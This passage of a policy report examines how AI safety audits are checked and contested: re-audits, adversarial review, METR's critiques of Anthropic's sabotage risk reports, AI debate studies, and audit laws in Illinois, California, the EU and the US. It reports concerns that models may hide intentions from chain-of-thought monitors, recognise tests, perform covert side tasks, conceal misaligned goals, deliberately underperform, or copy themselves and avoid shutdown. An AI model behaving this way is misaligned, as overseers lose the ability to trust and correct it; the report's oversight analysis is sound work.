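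Repeating the full audit catches the widest range of mistakes but is hard to justify for every system. Brundage and colleagues put the lowest likely cost of a basic audit at $300,000. At that price, repeating the audit for the 780 systems that one auditor had cleared in the example would cost $234 million. Independent auditors would find another 42 serious flaws, at about $5.6 million each. With a correlation of 0.5, they would find 21, at about $11 million each. Either amount could be well worth paying if the flaw might cause a catastrophe, but not if the developer would have found and fixed it cheaply a week later. These figures also exclude the time of the developer's staff and the extra risk of leaks.

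Partial re-checks are much cheaper than a full second audit, and they work well for repeated mistakes. If an auditor has invented 10 of its results, a random re-check of 20% of all its results has an 89% chance of including at least one invented result. That helps explain why repeating a fifth of the readings could discipline pollution auditors in Gujarat. If only one result is bad, the chance of finding it falls to 20%. To find a single decisive error, it makes more sense to choose the sample deliberately, as OpenAI did when it re-examined the software problems that its model kept failing.

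The audited company can sometimes do a useful re-check itself, as when OpenAI repeated METR and Redwood's test of how complete their Hugging Face transcripts were.

Reviewing the first auditor's working papers is usually the best place to start, because it costs little and requires no further access to the model. The reviewer in New York had less to work with, mostly published summaries, and still found many possible problems. But if the auditor's evidence is false or incomplete, a reviewer who sees only the auditor's notes will have the same problem. Reading the first Hugging Face draft more carefully would not have uncovered the transcripts that OpenAI's search had left out, though the reviewer could have noticed that nobody had measured how much was missing and asked someone to do so.

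Parallel teams are most useful where the answer depends on judgement, such as how to score a model that cheats. Several teams could analyse one secure collection of evidence, so the developer would have to gather it only once. They should reach their conclusions before reading one another's, to avoid an information cascade. But any gap in the collection would affect all of them. If five teams had analysed the Hugging Face transcripts after the second visit, all five would have been missing roughly 70% of the relevant activity, and their agreement would have made the findings look much more reliable than they were. At least one team therefore needs the right to gather its own evidence.

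## Does adversarial challenge find errors that a single report misses?

A second auditor usually gathers evidence and reaches its own conclusion, whereas a challenger starts from someone else's conclusion and tries to show that it is wrong. In the simplest version, an assigned critic attacks a report. In a version closer to a trial, two sides argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either of them. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

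### What readers can learn from biased sources

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when someone can learn the truth from people who all want to influence her decision. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but can't falsify it.

Suppose an AI model has failed 6 of 10 safety tests, and its developer truthfully states that it failed "at most 6". A trusting reader might guess 3, while a sceptical reader assumes the worst, which is 6. If all readers are sceptical, a developer whose model failed only 4 tests will give the exact number, because a vaguer statement would lead readers to assume more failures. The reader then learns the truth from the developer alone. This works only if she knows that the tests took place, that the developer has the results, and which way the developer wants to sway her.

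Adding a critic who has the same test records and wants the number to look high leads even a trusting reader to the true figure, 6. If the reader's guess is too low, the critic gains by publishing that figure. If the guess is too high, the developer gains by publishing it.

This result holds only if both sides have the evidence and want opposite things. A critic without the records can only tell the reader to be suspicious. The two sides may also share an interest in silence, for example if an auditor and a developer both want the auditor's visits to continue. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition between interested parties is not generally enough when the reader is poorly informed or naive. This matters for audits because people in the earlier experiment on withheld numbers were less suspicious of silence than they should have been.

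### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Milgrom and Roberts took the evidence as given. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked who would bother to collect it. An example with invented numbers makes their argument easier to follow.

An investigator can search for evidence that a model is dangerous and, separately, for evidence that it is safe. Each search costs her $10,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. If she finds only evidence of danger, a regulator blocks the model. If she finds only evidence of safety, the regulator approves it at once. If she finds both or neither, the model goes through the ordinary review. The regulator can't see how hard she worked, so it can only pay her according to the decision. She could get the ordinary review by doing nothing, so the regulator pays a bonus only when the model is blocked or approved without that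 review.

One search gives her a 30% chance of the bonus, and two give her a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because evidence on both sides cancels out. The second search adds 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $83,333 for her to do it. At that bonus, the regulator pays an average of $35,000 for $20,000 of work. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would add nothing to her chances, and no bonus would persuade her to do it.

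With two advocates, each earns a bonus only if her side wins. Searching gives her a 21% chance of earning it (0.3 × 0.7), so a bonus of about $47,600 is enough, and the regulator pays $20,000 on average for the same two searches. The advocates also have less chance to mislead anyone. A single investigator who found evidence on both sides would lose her bonus by reporting all of it, so she is tempted to hide the evidence for one side. An advocate is also tempted to hide evidence, but her opponent is searching for it.

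Adversarial challenge loses its advantage if the regulator can check the work directly, as the colleges in Gujarat did by repeating auditors' readings. The advantage also depends on evidence for each side being about equally hard to find. In AI, the developer already holds most of the evidence on both sides, and usually nobody pays an advocate to argue that its model is dangerous.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Michael Block and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which participants played two disputants and a judge who had to discover hidden facts. Under the adversarial procedure the disputants questioned each other, and under the inquisitorial one the judge asked the questions. The inquisitorial procedure uncovered the truth more often when one disputant knew the facts and the other knew nothing, but the adversarial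 procedure did better when the less informed disputant had a partial clue.

A critic who has only a developer's published report knows little more than the disputant who knows nothing, so an investigator with the right to ask questions is probably more useful at that stage. Critics are more useful when they have their own evidence. Hugging Face, for example, had logs from its own servers and could have used them to dispute OpenAI's account of the attack.

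### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports combine the two procedures, since METR criticises a text that Anthropic has written and can also put questions to the company. The series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that help to cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an external one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

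METR's reviewers had been working since August. They read the unredacted report, the internal review and some of the underlying data, and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. One assumption concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep them but stop writing them down, and anyone who monitors its reasoning will be falsely reassured. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

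In this case, challenge found an error that the report's authors and internal reviewers had missed. The result also depended heavily on Anthropic's willingness to investigate itself. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power it had used for the newer model. To check for misrepresentation, METR had wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but it managed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

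An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant objections and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR still agreed that the risk was low, though one disagreement had slightly reduced its confidence.

METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic revised its report by 3 March. METR (2026) then published a review of each version so that outsiders could see what the challenge had changed. According to the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the revision resolved two significant objections and six minor ones.

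Most of these objections were about gaps in the argument, which Anthropic could fix by rewriting. The remaining objections mostly called for new experiments. METR thought that Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial test scenarios and that Anthropic had not studied this in enough depth. If the model does recognise them, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR had made much the same objection to the pilot report five months earlier, but a reviewer can't make the company run the experiments.

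METR reported that Anthropic had answered some objections satisfactorily in private correspondence, but the public can't assess those answers. In the same correspondence, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but thought uncaught mistakes in the other experiments were slightly more likely.

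METR again agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but it was uncertain about one of the report's four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It also said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A review before the release could not have used that evidence.

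### Listing the ways a safety case could be false

A reviewer can attack a safety case more systematically by listing specific reasons why each part might be false, which engineers call defeaters. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed this method, called eliminative argumentation. A defeater may attack the evidence, the step from the evidence to a claim, or the claim itself. The safety case's author must show that each defeater is wrong, change the case, or openly accept the remaining doubt.

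In its February 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raised objections that fit the method well, although it did not use the term "defeater".

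| What the objection attacks | Why that part could be false | State of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Five employees first gave other answers, and one of them never directly said that the model fell short | METR expected Anthropic to correct the report |
| The step from evidence to claim | The lowest answer on offer was a chance below 50%, so somebody who thought it was 45% would count as a "no" | The survey can't answer this |
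| The claim about the model | Opus 4.6 might be more capable than staff realised | METR's own tests, and months of public use, suggested it was not |
| The step from claim to conclusion | AI that did all the work except choosing the direction of research could still speed it up enormously | The report did not answer this |

Anthropic had followed up with the five employees individually and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no particular reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but pointed out that Anthropic had approached only people whose answers implied more risk. The survey's title also stated that its purpose was to decide whether the model had reached a danger level, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

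METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of the outside evidence in the third row. The challenge therefore did not change the conclusion, but it removed most of the support Anthropic had offered for it. Someone who read only that METR agreed the risk was very low would miss this, and might trust the same kind of survey when Anthropic used it for a stronger model.

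One weakness of this method is that whoever writes the list can leave out the hard questions. A developer that lists its own defeaters may choose ones it can answer. An outsider will choose differently but can't list problems it hasn't been told about.

Anthropic's first risk report, published in February, did not consider the platforms where paid contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. This left a gap in the section on chemical and biological weapons, which METR did not review. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic ran these conversations without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. In August, Anthropic disclosed the gap and changed its rating for February from "very low" to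 "low", though it found no clearly concerning misuse. Even a careful critic of the February report would probably have missed the gap, because the report made no false claim about the platforms.

Anthropic also gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it what the August draft misrepresented or left out. After 24 minutes the model called the draft largely faithful, but it criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but The Next Web reports that the company released the document without addressing them more fully. An AI critic can search far more internal material than a visiting reviewer, but this one was assessing its own developer's account of models like itself.

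### The reviews of gpt-oss and of biological risk

OpenAI brought in critics earlier, while it was still testing gpt-oss, the downloadable model described in the first section. A developer can't recall a model once people can download it, so objections after release are of little use. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the tests, according to OpenAI's August 2025 model card. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It clarified its account, ran new analyses and reported some results more fully. It still concluded that, even after hostile training, the model did not reach the company's "High" level of danger.

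SecureBio's pilot review takes this approach to the biological chapter of Anthropic's August report. The assessor needs the non-public data behind the company's rating and answers to follow-up questions. Anthropic's ratings in this field depend heavily on the judgement of a few experts, so a reviewer who can read the experts' detailed comments could find disagreements that a summary leaves out.

None of the completed reviews made a company change its main conclusion, most likely because the models they covered posed little catastrophic risk, as the reviewers also believed. If so, the reviews are a weak test of whether challenge would stop a company that was badly wrong. METR's November 2026 review came closer to testing this, because it disputed whether Anthropic's models were still below an early warning threshold.

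### AI debates before less-informed judges

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth when an equally able opponent tries to expose them.

The early experiments mostly used questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between people, and 74% after talking to a single expert, who might be arguing for either answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024, and human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried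 a wider range of tasks. Debate again beat a single adviser, but when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, it did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

Those models are now far behind the best ones. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on real controversies by having people judge claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Debate between two AI advisers improved accuracy by 4% to 10% over a single adviser, with the largest gain on the Covid-19 claims. The gain was larger for people who began with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics, so debate may have the smallest effect on people who most need persuading.

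Other work from 2025 suggests that debate gets less reliable as the gap in ability grows. Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker AI system could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the better of two chess players would expect to score about 91%, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate game and less than 14% of the time in the other three. Debate was the most reliable of the four, but still too unreliable to depend on as a safeguard.

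In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes, who later founded METR, and Christiano described one reason debate can fail, which they had found in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a mistake in it. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake, and the judge can't tell this argument from a correct one that the opponent simply dislikes. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem in theory, but only for arguments that don't depend on very small differences in probability.

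In many of the story experiments, debaters could quote the hidden text and the judge could see that the quotations were genuine. Public arguments about AI audits often lack verified quotations. If a developer has redacted the key passage, neither side can quote it, and the judge can only compare the speakers' reputations. Debate would work better before an official who could read the redacted evidence.

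### Tests that opponents design together

Some disputes continue because the two sides have never agreed on what would settle them. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The participants spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and looking for earlier events that ought to change their minds. The institute published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

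The two groups barely converged. The worried group's median estimate fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed at about 0.1%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar body would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but the researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

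The exercise did clarify why the groups disagreed. They mostly agreed about the next few years and understood each other's arguments, but they disagreed about how quickly the world could change and how much evidence an unprecedented danger requires. Much of the dispute was about timing, since the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%.

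A joint test should work better in an audit, where the questions are narrower. METR complained in March that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. The two could have chosen 20 such tasks and agreed that Anthropic would withdraw its claim if the model completed more than, say, five. Both would then find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result. They would still have to worry that the model was deliberately underperforming.

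### Money, delay, easy targets and lost access

A developer has more money, staff and evidence than its critics, but this advantage is partly offset because a critic needs to find only one serious flaw in the developer's argument. METR found the problems with Anthropic's survey by reading the questions and asking about the answers, which took access but not a large budget. The right to demand particular documents is therefore probably more useful to a critic than extra money. A developer could still overwhelm a small team with documents, but letting the critic choose a few records at random would reduce that danger.

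Challenge can also make a sound finding look doubtful. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", and cigarette companies spent decades funding research and experts to keep the harm from smoking in dispute. This can happen without any plan to deceive. In a 1973 experiment by Allan Lind, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, law students bought pieces of evidence for a mock trial. Advocates whose client looked likely to lose searched harder than neutral investigators did, and their case made the evidence seem more evenly balanced than it was. An AI developer facing a harsh audit would have the same motive, as would a rival that wanted to delay a competitor's release.

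Simple rules would help, such as requiring challengers to state by a fixed deadline who pays them, which claim they dispute, and what evidence would settle the matter. Restrictions on a model could stay in force during the dispute, so that the developer gains nothing by prolonging it. These rules would shut out some honest critics whose worries are justified but vague, so there should be a way to reopen a case when new evidence appears.

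Reviewers may also focus on the flaws that are easiest to criticise. A vague sentence is quicker to criticise than an experiment nobody has run, and a long list of small corrections can make a review look more thorough than it is. METR grades its objections by severity, which makes this problem visible. Its October 2025 figures are mildly encouraging, since the significant objections fell by about as much as the minor ones. But METR assigns the grades itself, and it can't grade objections about something like the contractors' platforms if nobody thought to ask about them.

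The hardest problem is that a developer can respond to hostile treatment by no longer inviting reviewers. So far this has not happened to METR at Anthropic, which kept working with METR after it called the company's evidence inadequate in May 2026, and in October gave it more freedom to publish. In METR's pilot assessment that spring, four developers accepted terms that gave them no veto over its industry-wide report, although METR said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". But these companies had chosen to take part, and a developer that stayed away for fear of a hostile review would not appear in the record. METR's reviewers were also courteous, shared drafts and usually agreed with the company in the end. Developers would be much less willing to volunteer for a trial with lawyers on each side.

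Adversarial challenge can depend less on a manager's willingness to tolerate it if someone else has the power to order it. Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group that helps choose its directors, to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review by the time the August report came out.

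## Which rules require independent audits, and who may contest the findings?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to undergo an independent audit. Illinois has passed a law that will require audits from 2028. California regulates auditors but does not require developers to hire them, and the European Union relies mainly on a voluntary code. All these rules contain more detail about who may audit a developer than about who may dispute the result. Two older systems, which cover online platforms in Europe and air accidents in the United States, have working procedures for handling disagreement.

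### Illinois: a compulsory audit of compliance

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law". Governor JB Pritzker signed the act in early July 2026, after it passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

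The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning the developer's shares would presumably count, but it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic or METR's free use of models would.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the part of the act about frameworks, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the developer's models are safe enough, so a developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

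Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The auditor can see unredacted material, but the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but could leave a later reviewer with few working papers to check.

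Nobody has a formal right to dispute the auditor's findings. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the agency. The agency must review developers' reports, but the act says only that it "may" review the public's. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A critic who thinks an audit missed something can write to the agency or the attorney general, but neither has to reply.

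### California and New York: auditors without compulsory audits

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the scheme voluntary, and under the law's text no developer has to use one of these organisations.

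A designated auditor may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses but can't depend on that company for its operations or management. The agency will write procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest, poor documentation or misleading reports.

Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some claims. Under the final version, an injured person can argue that a clean audit was wrong, use the court's powers to obtain evidence, and get a ruling. This may be the strongest way to contest an audit under the new state laws, but it is open only to people who have already been harmed and can afford to sue.

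The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits it covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The complaint must concern the auditor's conduct, so someone who thinks an honest auditor made a mistake would have a weaker case.

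Auditors can't seek a job with the audited company during the audit. Lawmakers dropped a proposal to extend this ban for 12 months after the audit. The longer ban would have done more to stop auditors from being lenient in the hope of a job.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires no independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois closely followed the amended New York law and California's earlier SB 53 but added an audit requirement. All three laws require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, and a developer could meet that requirement by describing a very limited arrangement.

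### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show they are doing so by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Most leading developers signed its chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused.

The code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model alongside their own staff. This isn't required if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process. Developers are also exempt if they can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The code doesn't count evaluators as independent if they depend on the developer financially, operationally or for their management.

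The Commission's AI Office receives a report on each model, including the external evaluators' reports where confidentiality agreements allow. The public may get only a summary. The Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, and under the act it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Office that the developer has broken the rules.

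The code's most useful provision for critics applies after a model's release. Signatories promise to give some outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must meet certain conditions, such as not misusing personal data. The developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These evaluators can therefore challenge an official evaluation with new evidence, although the developer doesn't have to respond.

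### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The two-page accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no new regulatory requirements.

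The accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Desai points out that the hardest moment comes when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow the audit's scope. Under the accord, the board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems. Even an independent committee is part of the company, and outside critics have no right to address it.

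### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July with three colleagues. In September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

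The bill would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit on almost the same terms as in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would also need ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. "Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a judgement on which competent verifiers could easily disagree.

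An under secretary in the Department of Commerce would license the verifiers, which would have to show that they were independent of the whole AI industry. This requirement could exclude consulting firms that sell AI services, depending on how the department defined independence. Each verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold the finished report.

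A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives it a strong reason to look for flaws, but also to protect itself by listing every conceivable one. The bill protects it from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct, not just negligence, by "clear and convincing evidence".

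The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier in writing what it was doing about each recommendation. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was adequate, and the government would receive a summary. The under secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" findings. The bill doesn't require a different verifier for this, so the first one could check its own work.

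The bill also includes a procedure for excessive redactions. If federal or participating state officials asked for a review, the under secretary would have to examine the redaction and rule within 30 days. METR cannot get such a ruling when it objects to Anthropic's redactions, and the bill would not let the verifier or an outside critic demand one either.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the developer could ask for a rapid hearing and then go to court. The secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Nobody has an equivalent right to challenge a decision to leave a dangerous model in use.

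The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. It was written with the Illinois, New York and California laws in mind. If it passed before 2028, the first compulsory state audits might never take place. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier federal draft that also proposed licensed verifiers and included a section on whistleblowers. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such section.

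*AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) supports the bill because the public learned about the summer's hacking incidents only when the companies chose to disclose their part in them. Freedman and Hadfield argue that licensing would create a market for verifiers and give insurers a basis for pricing AI risk. This seems plausible, since today's evaluators mostly depend on invitations. But the developer would still choose its verifier, so verifiers might compete by being lenient, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

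| Rule | Who chooses | Who pays | Test of independence | What the public gets | Who oversees auditors | Who may contest a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (voluntary, in use) | Developer | Left to the parties | No financial, operational or management dependence | Summaries where needed to manage risk | No licensing body; the AI Office supervises developers | Companies that use a model can complain about its developer |
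| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | No financial interest in either direction; no pay for results | Summary and redacted report | Nobody | Nobody has a formal right |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (in stages to 2029) | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | No dependence or control; no relationship likely to impair objectivity | Information about auditors | Government Operations Agency | Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct; parties to a lawsuit can dispute an audit |
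| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No audit required | No audit required | None | The developer's account of how it uses third parties | Nobody | No audit to contest |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Developer | Not specified | The word "independent", undefined | No report to the public among the four layers | Nobody | Nobody has a formal right |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Developer, from licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Developer may pay for compliance audits; not specified for verifiers | Independence from the AI industry, to be defined by regulation | Summary and redacted report | Under secretary of commerce | Government can order a reassessment or review redactions; developer can respond |

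### Platforms that must answer their auditors

Since August 2023, Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Each platform chooses its auditor, but it cannot choose one that has sold it related services in the previous 12 months or audited it for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. If the opinion is negative or includes comments, the auditor must also recommend specific changes and say how quickly the platform should make them.

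The platform then has one month to write an implementation report. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential passages from the public versions, but it must send the full texts to the Commission and explain what it removed.

The auditor can't force the platform to accept its advice, but Article 37 requires the platform to respond, even if the audit is embarrassing. This creates a public record of disagreements that a regulator, journalist or later auditor can follow up. METR's reviews of Anthropic have produced something similar, but with Anthropic's cooperation.

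The case of X, formerly Twitter, shows that such an audit does not settle whether a platform has complied. The Commission opened an investigation in December 2023, during the first year that X's auditors had to cover. It announced provisional findings in July 2024, and the platforms published their first audits later that year. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data, keeping an inadequate public archive of its advertising, and misleading users by selling the blue tick that used to mean a verified account.

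The audit and the investigation differed in ways that would also matter for AI. A yearly audit has to cover dozens of obligations, whereas the Commission spent two years on a few and could demand documents itself. The Commission could disagree with the auditor, and X's response to the audit didn't settle the Commission's case. X could challenge the fine in court. The third violation also made the audit harder to contest, because researchers without access to the data couldn't test what X or its auditor had concluded from it.

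### How companies take part in air-accident investigations

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates air accidents in the United States. It has its own investigators and the power to demand evidence, but with only about 400 staff it can't employ an expert on every aircraft part. It therefore invites organisations with relevant knowledge to join an investigation as "parties". These usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union.

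The parties' specialists work in groups under an NTSB investigator. They examine wreckage, read records, interview witnesses and check the factual reports. The rules exclude lawyers, insurers and people who represent anyone claiming damages. When the facts are complete, the NTSB's staff analyse them without the parties. The parties may submit proposed findings before the Board votes on the probable cause.

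In 1994, for example, a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. Boeing suggested that a pilot's use of the rudder could explain the crash, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder. Both had access to the same facts, and each had an obvious interest in its own theory. In 1999 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a jammed valve had most likely made the rudder move in the opposite direction to the pilot's command.

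After the report, a party or anyone else with a direct interest can petition the Board to reconsider. The petition must present new evidence or show that a finding is wrong, and the parties can comment on it. Relatives of victims can petition even though they couldn't join the investigation.

However, the Board itself decides these challenges to its own work. Yatish Joshi's daughter died in 2006 while piloting a small plane in Indiana, and the NTSB attributed the crash to her flying. He commissioned an engineering investigation and petitioned the Board, which rejected his case. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that it could not review the report or the rejection.

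### Criticisms of the party system, and a version for AI

The main criticism is that the companies helping to establish the facts may face huge lawsuits over them. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study the NTSB commissioned, the research organisation RAND warned that this conflict of interest could undermine the process. It recommended using more experts from universities, government laboratories and other bodies with no stake in the result. Victims' families also complain that companies learn the facts early and can prepare their defence while the families wait.

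Some rules limit these problems. Courts can't admit the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over its wording. The NTSB can also punish parties that misuse their position. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation of a door panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines jet, because Boeing had given reporters non-public details.

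In 2026 METR proposed a more structured process for investigating serious AI incidents, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them in depth. They could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. METR suggested an early, narrower report, because a full investigation could take weeks or months. The proposal shares the NTSB's emphasis on independent investigators with deep access, but it asks companies to cooperate and creates no public agency.

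Under a party system, OpenAI and Hugging Face could both have supplied specialists to the Hugging Face investigation and checked the factual draft. OpenAI could have corrected errors and submitted its own explanation of the attack, but it couldn't have commented on the structure and tone of the investigators' analysis. A public investigator would have decided which dates and questions to cover.

The party system works best when the parties have different interests and each knows something useful. In an air accident investigation, an airline, a manufacturer and a union can often expose one another's omissions. In many AI incidents, only the developer knows how the model works, and there may be no outside victim with its own logs. Copying the party system without public investigators who understand frontier models would give the developer most of the influence over the findings.

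### What a right to contest requires

To contest an audit's findings, a critic needs preserved evidence, someone able to examine it, protection from retaliation, and a body that must respond by a deadline. The AI rules only partly meet these needs.

| Rule | Evidence kept | Second examination | Protection for insiders and researchers | Deadline and duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Safety documents, for ten years | AI Office can test models or appoint experts | EU whistleblower law; promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators | Limit on delaying publication; no duty to answer evaluators |
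| Illinois SB 315 | Audit report and redacted text | None | Whistleblowers protected; no clause for outside researchers | None for disputes |
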